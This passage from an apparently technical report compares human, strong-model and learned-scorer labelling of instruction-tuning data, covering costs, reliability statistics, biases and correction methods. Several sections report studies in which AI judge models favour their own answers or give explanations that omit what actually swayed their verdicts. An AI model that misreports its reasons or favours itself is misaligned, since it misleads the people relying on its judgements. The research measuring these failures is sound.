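Falling prices also move the break-even point. If the price of an Opus label fell 13-fold and nothing else changed, the pool size above which a scorer is cheaper would rise from 26,700 examples to about 230,000. The price of human checking does not follow the same trend. Having people check 500 examples at two minutes each costs $417, more than five times Haiku's batch price for grading a million.

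### Retired versions, terms of use and confidential data

A strong model accessed through a provider can change or disappear. OpenAI's price list no longer includes text-davinci-003, which generated the Alpaca data, or the preview versions of GPT-4 that Ge et al. and Song et al. used. Anyone extending those labels to new examples would probably need a different model, whose scores might not be comparable.

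The model behind some names can also change. OpenAI says that two of its names ending in "latest" currently refer to particular GPT-5.6 models and will refer to newer ones as it releases them. If the model changed halfway through grading a pool, the two halves could follow different standards. It is safer to use a fixed version, record its name with the labels, and keep the rubric and the model's full answers.

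A learned scorer avoids this problem if the developer holds a copy of its weights, but not if it exists only on a provider's system. OpenAI, for example, is winding down its fine-tuning service. The service no longer accepts new users, and customers' existing fine-tuned models will remain available only until OpenAI retires their base models.

Terms of use can restrict what a developer does with the labels. OpenAI's ban on training competitors with its models' output, which led to the Dolly dataset, may apply here, since a grade is also output. Training a scorer to reproduce thousands of grades raises the issue more directly than using grades once to discard bad examples. A developer planning to sell the tuned model should check the current terms for both uses. Open-weight models have their own licences, which may also limit the use of their output.

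Sending examples to a provider may be unacceptable if they contain medical records, customers' messages or trade secrets. For certain models, Anthropic and OpenAI charge 10% more to process requests in a chosen region, so grading a million examples with Opus in batch would cost $3,300 instead of $3,000. Regional processing may satisfy a rule about where the data goes, but the data still leaves the developer's systems.

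Ge and colleagues say one of the main reasons they developed CaR was local use, and its scorer is small enough to run without an outside provider. A developer could also run a larger open-weight model locally and have it apply a new rubric without training. Confidential data also limits who can label by hand. A hospital might let its own doctors read patient records but could hardly share those records with crowd workers, so each human label would take up expensive professional time.

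### Dividing the work between labellers

Developers can combine labellers instead of using only the cheapest. In a common arrangement, people write the guideline and label a small check set. A strong model then labels the check set and a larger seed set, and the developer compares its check-set labels with people's before continuing. The developer then trains a scorer on the seed set and uses it to grade the rest of the pool. Finally, people decide some of the cases that the automatic labels leave in doubt.

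The table applies this arrangement to a million examples, using Opus 5.5 in batch mode, a 7-billion-parameter scorer, and people who take two minutes per label at $25 an hour. The label counts at each stage are illustrative.

| Stage | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People label a check set | 500 | $417 |
| Opus labels a seed set | 20,000 | $60 |
| The scorer trains and grades the pool | 1,000,000 | $55 |
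| People decide hard cases | 2,000 | $1,667 |

The total cost is about $2,200. People supply 0.25% of the labels but account for 95% of the cost, so the most useful way to save money is to choose carefully which cases they label. Replacing the scorer with Opus would add about $2,900. Replacing both Opus and the scorer with Haiku would save about $40 but risk poorer labels.

An example is worth a person's time if their judgement could change whether it is selected. If the selection budget allows 10,000 examples, a person's judgement may move the example ranked 10,050th into the training set, but will almost certainly not move the one ranked 800,000th. Developers can therefore send people the examples near the cut-off and those on which the strong model and the scorer disagree. But a fluent, false answer may get a high score from both and so never be sent to a person. People should therefore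 also check a random sample of the examples selected by the automatic labellers.

A routing system decides more formally which labels should come from people. Wang (2025), in *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models*, describes HyPER, which does this for comparisons between two responses. It works in three steps:

1. The system describes each comparison with tags, such as the subject of the request and its difficulty.
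2. A performance prediction model estimates how good a reward model would be after training on a particular mixture of human and AI labels.
3. The system tries many mixtures and chooses the one with the highest predicted performance. It sends the comparisons marked for human labelling to people and the rest to a language model.

The prediction model predicts how a whole mixture of human and AI labels will affect training, rather than whether the AI's label is likely to be wrong on a single comparison. Suppose a language model is often wrong about both poetry and medical advice, but only its errors about medical advice make the reward model worse. HyPER can use the human labels on medical advice, whereas a system that looked only for errors would split them between the two.

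In Wang's experiments, the chosen mixtures of human and AI labels produced better reward models than either kind alone. Having people label everything would have cost more and produced worse reward models, at least with these annotators. Human labels helped most on requests of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns. Wang also tested the approach on datasets and base models that were not used to train the prediction model.

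HyPER has its own fixed cost because its prediction model has to learn from comparisons that already have both human and AI labels. A developer starting in a new field may need to pay for both kinds of label before the routing can save any money. HyPER chooses labels for training reward models, so its results do not directly show which labels would best select examples for instruction tuning.

Projects published in 2025 and 2026 divide the labeling work differently. For HelpSteer3-Preference, people made all the comparisons, so nearly all the cost is in the seed labels, but a reward model trained on them can then grade any number of responses.

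Tucano 2 Cool used a language model to produce its 500,000 seed labels. At Haiku's current batch price, that many labels would cost about $38, so a seed set of this size is no longer a major expense.

Rykov and colleagues used a strong model, GPT-4o, to mark errors in every example, so they did not need a scorer to finish the labelling. Simple rules removed badly formed labels, and an open-weight model removed refusals and subjective or incomplete questions. The filtering discarded 6,575 examples. Three people then checked 100 of the remaining ones. The researchers give a margin of error of up to 9.8 percentage points for a sample of that size, so the check could catch a serious failure but not a small drop in quality. Checking 400 examples would halve the margin and, at two minutes per example, take each checker a little over 13 hours.

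DataMaster saves money by running its cheap filters before the strong model grades anything. If the filters remove 90% of a million examples, grading the remaining 100,000 with Opus in batch costs $300 instead of $3,000. This is safe only if the filters rarely remove good examples, because the strong model never grades what they discard. A developer can test this by having the strong model grade a few hundred of the rejects, which would cost about a dollar.

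## How reliable the labels are

Reliable labels agree with what experts would say, stay the same when the labeller repeats the work, have no systematic bias, and separate good examples from bad ones. A labeller can meet one of these criteria and fail another. One that gave every example a 4 would be perfectly consistent, but its labels would be useless for selecting data.

### What errors do to the selected set

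Suppose a pool of 100,000 examples contains 20,000 good ones, and two labellers each pass or reject every example.

| | Tolerant labeller | Strict labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples passed | 18,000 (90%) | 12,000 (60%) |
| Bad examples passed | 16,000 (20%) | 4,000 (5%) |
| Size of the selected set | 34,000 | 16,000 |
| Good examples in the set | 53% | 75% |

The tolerant labeller finds many more of the good examples. But the pool has four bad examples for every good one, so passing even a fifth of the bad ones nearly fills half the set with them. If g is the share of good examples in the pool, a the share of good examples that pass and b the share of bad examples that pass, then:

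share of good examples in the set = g × a ÷ (g × a + (1 − g) × b)

On a test with equal numbers of good and bad examples, the ranking of these labellers would reverse, with the tolerant one right 85% of the time and the strict one 77.5%. A developer who relies on a single accuracy figure can therefore choose the wrong labeller. If the developer is selecting 10,000 examples, the good examples the strict labeller rejects hardly matter, unless it rejects most examples of one kind, as the AlpaGasus filter did with programming.

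*Legal Research Bench* (2026) reports how often models wrongly passed and wrongly failed items when grading legal research. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 agreed with legal experts about equally well, with kappas of 0.726 and 0.715. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed about 1.3 items for every item it wrongly passed, while the Gemini and Claude judges wrongly failed more than three for every one they wrongly passed. The benchmark uses GPT-5.4, partly because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out, which keeps its overall pass rate close to the experts'. Gemini might be better for choosing training data, since a smaller share of its errors are false passes.

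### Does an expert-trained scorer beat GPT-4?

Ge and colleagues argue that CaR's small scorer judges instruction data better than GPT-4 does. They assume that each expert revision of an Alpaca example is better than the original, so a good labeller should prefer the revision. The scorer preferred the revision far more often than GPT-4 did.

| Labeller | Accuracy on expert revisions | Accuracy on other prompts |
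|---|---|---|
| CaR's scorer | 84.25% | 78.12% |
| CaR's rejected first design | 72.44% | 45.00% |
| GPT-4 | 63.19% | 65.00% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.48% | 56.25% |

The first premise, that every revision is an improvement, is doubtful because the guideline required the experts to expand plain answers, even correct ones. Preferring the shorter original would therefore count as an error. GPT-4 preferred the original in 62.2% of its errors, or about 23% of all pairs. Ge and colleagues see this as a preference for GPT-like text, but the results do not show how many of those originals were worse than the revisions.

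In the other 37.8% of its errors, GPT-4 missed small changes that the experts had made. These cases were probably ties, because GPT-4 scored each version from 1 to 10. The scorer uses a finer scale and rarely produces a tie. Breaking these ties at random would have raised GPT-4's accuracy to about 70%.

The comparison also gives the scorer a large advantage, because it had trained on about 2,000 pairs from the same experts, pool and guideline. Ge and colleagues only prompted GPT-4, with general instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. A fairer test would have given GPT-4 the experts' guideline and some of their revisions, or fine-tuned a GPT model on the same pairs.

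The second column of results is better evidence, because the scorer had not trained on that kind of pair. Language experts chose between two models' answers to the 80 prompts of the Vicuna test set, and the scorer still led GPT-4 by 13 points. But with so few prompts, chance could produce a lead almost that large. The results support the conclusion that a small model can learn a particular group's standards better than GPT-4 can infer them from a general prompt, which is narrower than the conclusion Ge and colleagues draw.

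*Learn More, Forget Less* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a more favourable result for strong models. The paper tested whether GPT-4o could evaluate models tuned with GrADS, its gradient-based data selection method. Three professional annotators scored 200 answers from 1 to 5, using the same criteria as GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score matched their rounded average on 147 answers (73.5%), and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.79.

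These answers were tuned models' responses to questions about medicine, law and finance, not training examples. They probably also varied more in quality than an Alpaca response and its revision do. GPT-4o's good result here is compatible with GPT-4's poor one on the revisions, because a model may be able to tell a weak answer from a strong one and still miss an editor's improvements.

### Current models against experts

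*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models as judges in March and April 2026. The table gives kappas on two sets of paired answers. The MT-Bench set records which answer human experts preferred, and in each JudgeBench pair one answer is objectively correct. Position bias is how far a model's rate of choosing the first answer is from one half when each pair appears in both orders.

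| Judge | Kappa, MT-Bench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.038 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.083 |
| GPT-4o | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.045 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.192 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.057 |

Newer models are much better at finding the correct answer but hardly better at predicting which answer people prefer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on preferences and twentieth on correctness. A developer who wants to remove false answers from a pool should therefore not choose a labeller by how well it predicts people's preferences. Norman and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these models might do better in normal use.

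Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human choice on MT-Bench 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for the gap, cannot fully explain it, because 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77 if the three verdicts were equally common. The percentage excludes comparisons that people called a tie, and the kappa probably includes them, so much of the gap may come from the judges' failure to recognise ties.

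In specialist fields, agreement depends on what the experts are judging. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to sort answers into three categories by how fully they recalled facts. The model matched graduate annotators on 90% to 93% of the labels, with kappas from 0.82 to 0.88.

Model judges did much worse in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), where specialists compared AI tools' answers to doctors' questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists about the best tool but ranked the others differently. On a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to 1 (identical rankings), Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.467 on average, Claude Opus 4.8 0.267 and GPT-5.5 −0.200. The models also rated the tools further apart than the specialists did.

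Some studies find that a model agrees with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts chose between two research reports. GPT-5.5 made the same choice as an individual expert 68% of the time, while two experts made the same choice 58% of the time. The study used only ten pairs of reports, and the error range for the 68% figure is 54% to 80%.

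*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) points out that comparisons with a majority vote need more care. Suppose that three people and a model each judge 80% of answer pairs correctly and make their errors independently. Any two of the people will agree on 68% of the answer pairs, but the model will agree with the majority of the three on 74%. The model looks better than a person, though it is equally accurate, because the vote removes some of the people's errors. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports this problem in judgements of code summaries and similar texts. When human raters disagree, comparing a model with their pooled label often makes the model appear to match or surpass them.

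Learned scorers also make many errors. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) presents ReVeR, a 4-billion-parameter reward model that writes a rubric for each task. It scored 55.0% on the instruction-following part of RewardBench 2, and the next best reward model in the comparison scored 41.9%. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), most of RewardBench 2 consists of picking the best of four responses, so random choice would score about 25%.

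Small reward models come much closer to large ones when the labels reflect personal taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether a model can predict a particular user's preferences in three domains. The best large model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in each. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored between 66% and 75%, better than a 20-billion-parameter version. Greater size or general ability helps little when the label depends on information about the user that the labeller lacks.

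### Repeatability

Running the same grading prompt several times tests a model's repeatability without human labels, but it doesn't test whether the scores match human judgment. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each. Llama gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. However, Llama's scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average of nine people's ratings, and Qwen's only 0.340. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average. The human ratings were suspiciously uniform, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs of raters, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

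Repeatability also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. *Rating Roulette* (2025) measured how well three runs of the same judge agreed on MT-Bench, using a chance-corrected scale like kappa. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.507 and Llama 3.1 scored 0.265.

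Setting the temperature to 0 hides a model's uncertainty without removing it, and rewording the grading prompt can reveal it. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measured how much scores varied between wordings, treating values up to 0.10 as consistent. GPT-4o's values were 0.08 for helpfulness in HelpSteer2 and 0.06 for the fluency of summaries, while GPT-4o-mini's were 0.30 and 0.60. A developer using a small model should therefore try several wordings before grading a whole pool.

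### Length, position and self-preference

A bias changes which examples rank highest only if it affects some more than others. Adding half a point to every grade leaves the top 10,000 the same but lets more examples past a fixed threshold. How much a bias matters therefore depends on the pool and on how the labeller grades it.

Position bias affects methods that compare examples. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time. Its judgments were also the most repeatable in the study, because it kept making the same mistake. Small, cheap models tended to have the largest position bias, but some newer and larger models also had noticeable bias.

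The order in which two answers are shown seems to affect a labeller's verdict more when the right answer is hard to identify. Reversing the order changed Llama 3.3 70B's verdict on 7.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 25.3% of JudgeBench pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. Running both orders, as *LegalRewardBench* (2026) does for models that write their judgements, stops a labeller from favouring one position overall, but it can't reveal a preference when the labeller has none.

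Length bias appears to have become much smaller in strong models. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They used one English-language prompt for comparing pairs, and warn that the result may not hold for other prompts. Grading responses one at a time could still favour long ones, especially if the rubric rewards detail.

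Self-preference is harder to measure, because a model may rate its own answers highly when they are in fact better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies that separate self-preference from real differences in quality by adjusting for quality or by using tasks with checkable answers. Some still find that models favor others from the same family, and one finds that they favor models that merely behave like them.

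Ge and colleagues argue that ChatGPT shows self-preference because it gave about three quarters of Alpaca a score of at least 4.0, and another OpenAI model had written the responses. But a grader that scored all responses generously would produce the same scores. To show self-preference, they would have needed to compare these scores with ChatGPT's scores for equally good responses from other sources. Even if ChatGPT has this bias, it would have had little effect on a ranking of Alpaca, because one model wrote nearly all the responses. The bias matters more in a mixed pool, where it could cause human-written examples to be left out of the selection.

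Poor judgement can also look like self-preference. A model that gets a mathematics problem wrong may miss the error in its own answer, but it may equally miss an error in another model's answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controls for this by using other models of similar ability as a comparison. On a set of mathematics problems, this reduced measured self-preference by an average of 98.76%, and five of the 11 models showed none. For Qwen2.5 72B, it fell from 54.1% to 20.0%. But on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, most of the models still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

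Results on whether current models favour their own answers differ between tasks. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers in the clinical comparison, particularly on accuracy and usefulness. GPT-5.6 Sol credited its own answers with complete recall about 2 percentage points more often than people did, compared with 0.9 to 1.5 points for the other three models. In *Legal Research Bench*, each judge agreed least with the experts about models from its own provider. The paper cites this as evidence against leniency, but leniency could also lower agreement. The proportion of errors that were false passes would be more informative.

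### Correcting a model's scores without human labels

Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, try to repair a labeller's scores automatically. Their method, DS2, starts with a score transition matrix, which gives the probability that an example with a certain true score receives each possible rating. For the tolerant labeller in the earlier example, it would be:

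| True quality | Rated good | Rated bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Bad | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A perfect labeller's matrix would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Nobody knows the true scores, so DS2 assumes that each example has the same true score as its two nearest neighbours by embedding. Any disagreement among the three ratings must then come from the labeller.

The tolerant labeller would rate 34% of single examples good. If its errors on the three neighbours are independent, it would rate both members of a neighbouring pair good in 19.4% of cases, and all three neighbours good in about 15.2%. DS2 can count these frequencies and solve for the unknown rates:

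g × a + (1 − g) × b = 0.34
g × a² + (1 − g) × b² = 0.194
g × a³ + (1 − g) × b³ = 0.152

The solution is g = 0.2, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, the figures from the example. Swapping "good" and "bad" gives a second solution, but assuming that the labeller does better than chance rules it out. DS2 applies the same idea to six scores, from 0 to 5.

The matrix describes the labeller's errors in general but does not say which ratings are wrong. The correction therefore takes three more steps:

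1. DS2 measures how well each example's rating agrees with its neighbours' ratings.
2. It uses the matrix to estimate how many ratings at each score are wrong. Of the 34,000 examples that the tolerant labeller passed, this would be 16,000. It marks that number of examples as misrated, starting with those that agree least with their neighbours.
3. It replaces their ratings with the score that their neighbours favour. A confidence setting limits the changes, since otherwise many examples rated 5 would drop to 3, the most common score.

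DS2 then selects the examples with the highest corrected scores. When scores are equal, it favours those farthest from their neighbours to make the selection more diverse.

The nearest-neighbour assumption is weakest for factual errors. A true answer and a false one to the same question may differ by one word and have almost the same embedding. If a false answer has two correct neighbours, DS2 may raise its score. Pang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but expect averaging over the whole pool to offset some violations. They also point out that their rubric covers rarity, complexity and informativeness, so the scores depend less on correctness. This makes the assumption more plausible, but it also makes the labels less useful for finding false answers.

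Shared biases are another problem. If a labeller overrates three neighbouring examples because they are all long, the three ratings agree, and DS2 treats this as a sign of accuracy. Pang and colleagues support their assumption by showing that neighbours' scores were closer after correction. For Llama's ratings, the share of examples whose scores were, on average, within one point of their neighbours' rose from 58.3% to 78.8%. But the correction moves scores towards those of their neighbours, so it would produce this result even if the assumption were false.

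Training models on the selected data gives better evidence of how reliable the labels are. Pang and colleagues combined Alpaca, Dolly and three other datasets into a pool of 300,000 examples and had three models rate them. They used each model's ratings to select 10,000 examples, then tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each selection. The table gives average scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, truthfulness, reasoning and multilingual question answering.

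| Source of the ratings | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7 | 61.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 60.2 |

Training on a random 10,000 examples gave 57.4, and the full pool gave 57.7. Selecting with the raw ratings already gave most of the improvement over random selection. The diversity step probably does not explain this improvement, because choosing examples only by their distance from their neighbours gave 57.3. Corrected ratings from Mistral 7B, a small open model, worked better than raw ratings from GPT-4o-mini.

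The gains from correction itself are small and may be partly noise. With GPT-4o-mini's ratings, correction raised the average score across five benchmarks by 1.2 points, and 1.1 of those points came from one mathematics test. The tuned model's score on that test rose from 62.0 to 67.5, or 11 more correct answers out of 200. Scores on two of the other four benchmarks fell.

Results with other base models were less impressive. With Mistral 7B, selection using GPT-4o-mini's ratings gave 51.5 before correction and 52.0 after, compared with 49.3 for random selection. With Llama 2 7B, it gave 36.1 and 36.6, both below the 38.0 from training on the full pool. Pang and colleagues note that they have not tested the correction on more powerful labellers, which may leave fewer errors to fix.

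### Where labels stop telling examples apart

Even a fairly accurate labeller improves the selection little when nearly everything in the pool is good. If 95% of examples were good, the tolerant labeller would select a set that was about 99% good, an improvement of four percentage points. In the pool with 20% good examples, the same labeller improved the share by 33 points.

Models tuned on CaR's selection from Alpaca-GPT4, a cleaner version of Alpaca with responses by GPT-4, did worse than models tuned on the full dataset. Ge and colleagues think the scorer could not distinguish the better examples, so its selection was close to random. It had been trained to distinguish text-davinci-003's responses from experts' revisions, and two good GPT-4 responses may differ in quite different ways.

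Strong models also had trouble distinguishing good examples from bad in the same data. Ge and colleagues had Qwen1.5-110B-Chat and Qwen-Max score 2,000 of the examples, and each model gave full marks to more than 1,800. Using either model's scores to keep only the examples with full marks would therefore remove less than a tenth of them.

Selection may still help on clean data despite this failure. In the AlpaGasus experiments, using ChatGPT's grades to select 13,721 examples from a GPT-4 version of Alpaca did help. CaR usually selects only about 1,000. Discarding nearly all of a good dataset may do harm no matter how well the scorer ranks the examples, and a comparison with the full data cannot separate this effect from poor scoring.

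Changing the scale can break some ties. Pang and colleagues found that a model asked directly for scores from 0 to 5 tended to give most examples a 3. They instead asked for scores from 1 to 10, told the model to spread them out, and later merged the lowest four scores into one level and the highest two into another. But a model can follow the instruction to spread scores out by giving different scores to equally good examples. A developer can check the new scores by having people compare pairs of examples that used to tie and seeing whether they prefer the one with the higher score.

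## Explaining why an example was kept or dropped

A developer asked why a training set leaves out an example can give three kinds of answer. A stated reason is the explanation a labeller writes beside a score. An inspectable rule is a procedure that another person could read and apply to reach the same decision. A traceable origin is a record of who or what produced the label, and under which instructions.

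| Labeller | Stated reason | Inspectable rule | Traceable origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Available if the project asks for one | The guideline is readable, but the judgement is not | A guideline and an annotator, if the project kept the records |
| Strong model | Available for every example | The prompt and threshold are readable, but the scoring is not | A prompt and a model version |
| Learned scorer | Usually none | Readable only if the scorer is a simple formula | The labels it learned from and their source |

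A stated reason may not be the true one, even when a person gives it. For example, Hosking and colleagues' annotators seem to have rated some responses as less factual because they had a poor general impression of them.

### Reasons written after the score

With the AlpaGasus prompt, the model gives the score before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have produced the score. The explanation may still be correct, because the model could have detected the fault before writing the score. But it has to fit the score already given, and nothing in the procedure checks it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which lists eleven failures of automatic evaluation, identifies scoring before explaining as a cause of invented explanations.

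Some of the explanations that Chen and colleagues print are unreliable. ChatGPT gave "Animal: No, it's a vegetable" a 2.0, explaining that the response had classified a banana as an animal. When a request for a poster got an empty response, ChatGPT gave it 2.5, explaining that this was midway between completely inaccurate and completely accurate. By that reasoning, the empty response to the logo request should also have received 2.5, but it received 2.0.

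Asking for the explanation first lets it influence the score, but this does not always improve the labels. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model agreed more closely with human annotations when it gave the score first. Without the explanation, each judgement also took about 10 tokens instead of 150. The model graded short continuations from 0 to 2, so the result may not hold for long responses. Still, a developer who won't read the explanations has little reason to generate them.

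A learned scorer can also use explanations as input. In *Explanation-Guided Distillation for Human-Aligned LLM-Judges* (2026), a strong model first writes a structured explanation of each response, and a second model then learns to predict human ratings from the request, the response and the explanation. Because the second model also reads the response, it could learn to ignore the explanation.

### Testing whether the reason is the real one

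A reason is faithful if it names what actually affected the score. To test this, a developer can change only the feature named in the reason and have the labeller grade the training example again. If a response supposedly lost a point for lacking an example, adding one should raise the score. If adding an equally long sentence without an example also raises it, the labeller may be rewarding length.

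Strong models often give reasons that had little effect on their scores. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), language models reviewed 60 scientific papers containing planted wrong numbers. The reviews quoted the wrong numbers, but five such errors lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Even deleting the experiments and every table lowered the score by only about 6 points with Claude Opus and not at all with Claude Haiku. A developer reading these reviews would think the errors had mattered much more than they did. In a pilot, a model comparing the clean and altered papers side by side usually preferred the clean one, so grading one text at a time may be part of the problem.

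*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applied a similar test to health conversations. It kept each conversation and grading criterion the same but reversed the response, so the correct verdict should also reverse. The model's verdict reversed in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested judge models on scientific claims edited to overstate their evidence. The models were much better at ignoring harmless edits than at responding to meaningful ones.

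The opposite test changes something that should not matter. If the change alters the labeller's verdict, a faithful explanation should mention it. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two answers and give a reason. They attached invented dates to the answers, then swapped them. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was dated 2025 and the other 1950, but 42% of the time after the swap. None of the reasons from either model mentioned the dates.

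*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six models, found some exceptions. On factual questions, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3 235B in 57%. When they judged stories, these figures fell to 0% and 5%, although swapping the dates still changed how often each model chose the first story by about 30 percentage points. A model that explains its choices honestly on one kind of material may not do so on another. These models are older than current labellers, but a developer can easily guard against the problem by removing dates, authors' names and dataset names before grading.

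A stricter procedure may help. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compare summaries in three steps:

1. The model writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them.
2. It scores each summary from these notes alone and may not change them.
3. It ranks the summaries by their scores.

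The researchers first gave the models false labels for who had written each summary, then revealed the true ones. Models that gave a verdict directly changed it in 76% to 85% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% for models using the three steps. A prompt that only listed the four criteria did about as badly as the direct approach. But the printed version of that prompt puts the verdict before the explanation, so it is a poor test of whether reasoning first helps. The study covers only small models and gives no error ranges.

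Even imperfect explanations can help predict a model's answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had GPT-4.1 predict a model's answers to related questions, with and without that model's explanation of an earlier answer. In four conditions using GPT-3.5's explanations, the share of correct predictions rose by 11 to 17 percentage points. Most of the gain came from GPT-4.1 guessing more often, since its accuracy when it guessed hardly changed. The study tested general question answering, not grading.

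### Instruction Mining

An inspectable rule avoids the problem of faithfulness, because the rule itself makes the decision. The best-known attempt for instruction data is *Instruction Mining* (Cao, Kang and Sun, 2023), which predicts the loss of a tuned model from measurable features of its training data. The current version builds the rule as follows:

1. Mix Alpaca, OpenAssistant, Stack Exchange and wikiHow examples in random proportions to make 129 small training sets.
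2. Compute nine indicators for each set, averaged over its examples.
3. Tune a model on each set and measure its loss on a fixed evaluation set.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the logarithm of this loss from the indicators.

The indicators are input length, output length, perplexity, vocabulary diversity, the distance from an example to its sixth-nearest neighbour in embedding space, a reward score, and three scores from UniEval, a model trained to evaluate text, for naturalness, coherence and understandability.

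The fit uses least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of (actual log loss − predicted log loss)² over all the training sets. After Cao and colleagues dropped the less useful indicators, the formula was:

log(loss) = 0.0274 − 0.0078 × reward − 0.3212 × naturalness − 0.1520 × coherence + 0.4421 × understandability

A negative coefficient means that a higher value predicts a lower loss, and therefore better data. With the other indicators unchanged, raising average naturalness by 0.1 lowers the predicted loss by about 3%, while raising understandability by 0.1 increases it by about 4.5%. For a training set with a reward of 1.126, naturalness of 0.829, coherence of 0.961 and understandability of 0.867, the formula gives −0.010 for the logarithm of the loss. This corresponds to a predicted loss of 0.990, compared with an actual loss of 0.980.

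Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the coefficients are hard to interpret. According to the fit, more understandable text makes worse training data, which is odd. Cao and colleagues suggest that translation tasks, which UniEval may misjudge, explain this. A simpler explanation is that naturalness and understandability are correlated across the training sets, so the fit can hardly separate their effects. In the first version of the study, which used 78 training sets and included all the indicators, the coefficients for naturalness and understandability both had the opposite sign, though neither was distinguishable from zero.

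The first version also arrived at a different rule:

log(loss) = 1.0694 − 0.1498 × reward + 0.0000826 × length − 0.9350 × neighbour distance

The first rule marks a dataset down for longer responses and up for variety, and it does not use the three UniEval scores. Only the reward score appears in both rules. A developer using the first rule could have told a contributor that an example was too long, but the second rule has no term for length.

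The current formula accounts for about half of the variation in log loss (R² = 0.522), and the coherence coefficient could easily be zero. The researchers fitted the formula to averages over whole training sets but apply it to single examples, where the same relationship may not hold.

A more fundamental problem is that the formula is easy to read but its inputs are hard to explain. Nobody can tell why the reward model scores one response higher than another, and the other three inputs also come from a trained model. When Cao and colleagues removed the reward score and refitted the rule, the model tuned on the selected data had a loss of 0.762 on MT-Bench prompts, up from 0.711 and worse than the 0.746 for random data. The rule therefore depends heavily on a score that nobody can explain. A rule based on counting, such as the ratio of response length to instruction length, would be easier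 to inspect.

### Named attributes and tags

An attribute-based reward model gives a separate score for each named quality. HelpSteer2 supports this approach because its annotators rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity separately. Suppose a scorer gives a response 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence and 2 for helpfulness, with weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The weighted total is 3.4, so a cut-off of 3.5 would exclude the example. The developer can see from the separate scores, but not from a single reward score of 3.4, that one more point for helpfulness would have kept it.

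Each attribute score is still the output of a neural network, however, and its name may be misleading. A scorer trained on ratings in which correct answers were usually also detailed may give long answers high marks for "correctness". Separately named scores are most informative when they rank examples differently. If two scores rank every example in the same order, the second adds no information. *Rule-Based Rating and Selection of LLM Training Data* applies this idea by having a language model propose many rating rules, then evaluating the rules by how independent their scores are.

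Attributes can also describe a labeller that was not built around them. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimates how important 87 attributes are to strong models' verdicts, giving persuasiveness an importance of 0.943 and use of evidence 0.538. A developer can use such a profile to see what a labeller tends to reward, but it describes a pattern over many verdicts and may be wrong about any one of them.

Tags explain a different part of the decision by showing what an example is about. Niu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tags to Trees*, argue that clusters of embeddings are hard to interpret because their members might share a subject or only a style. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to attach specific tags such as "matrix decomposition", then arranged the tags in a tree under broader headings such as "linear algebra". A language model names the groups and moves misplaced tags.

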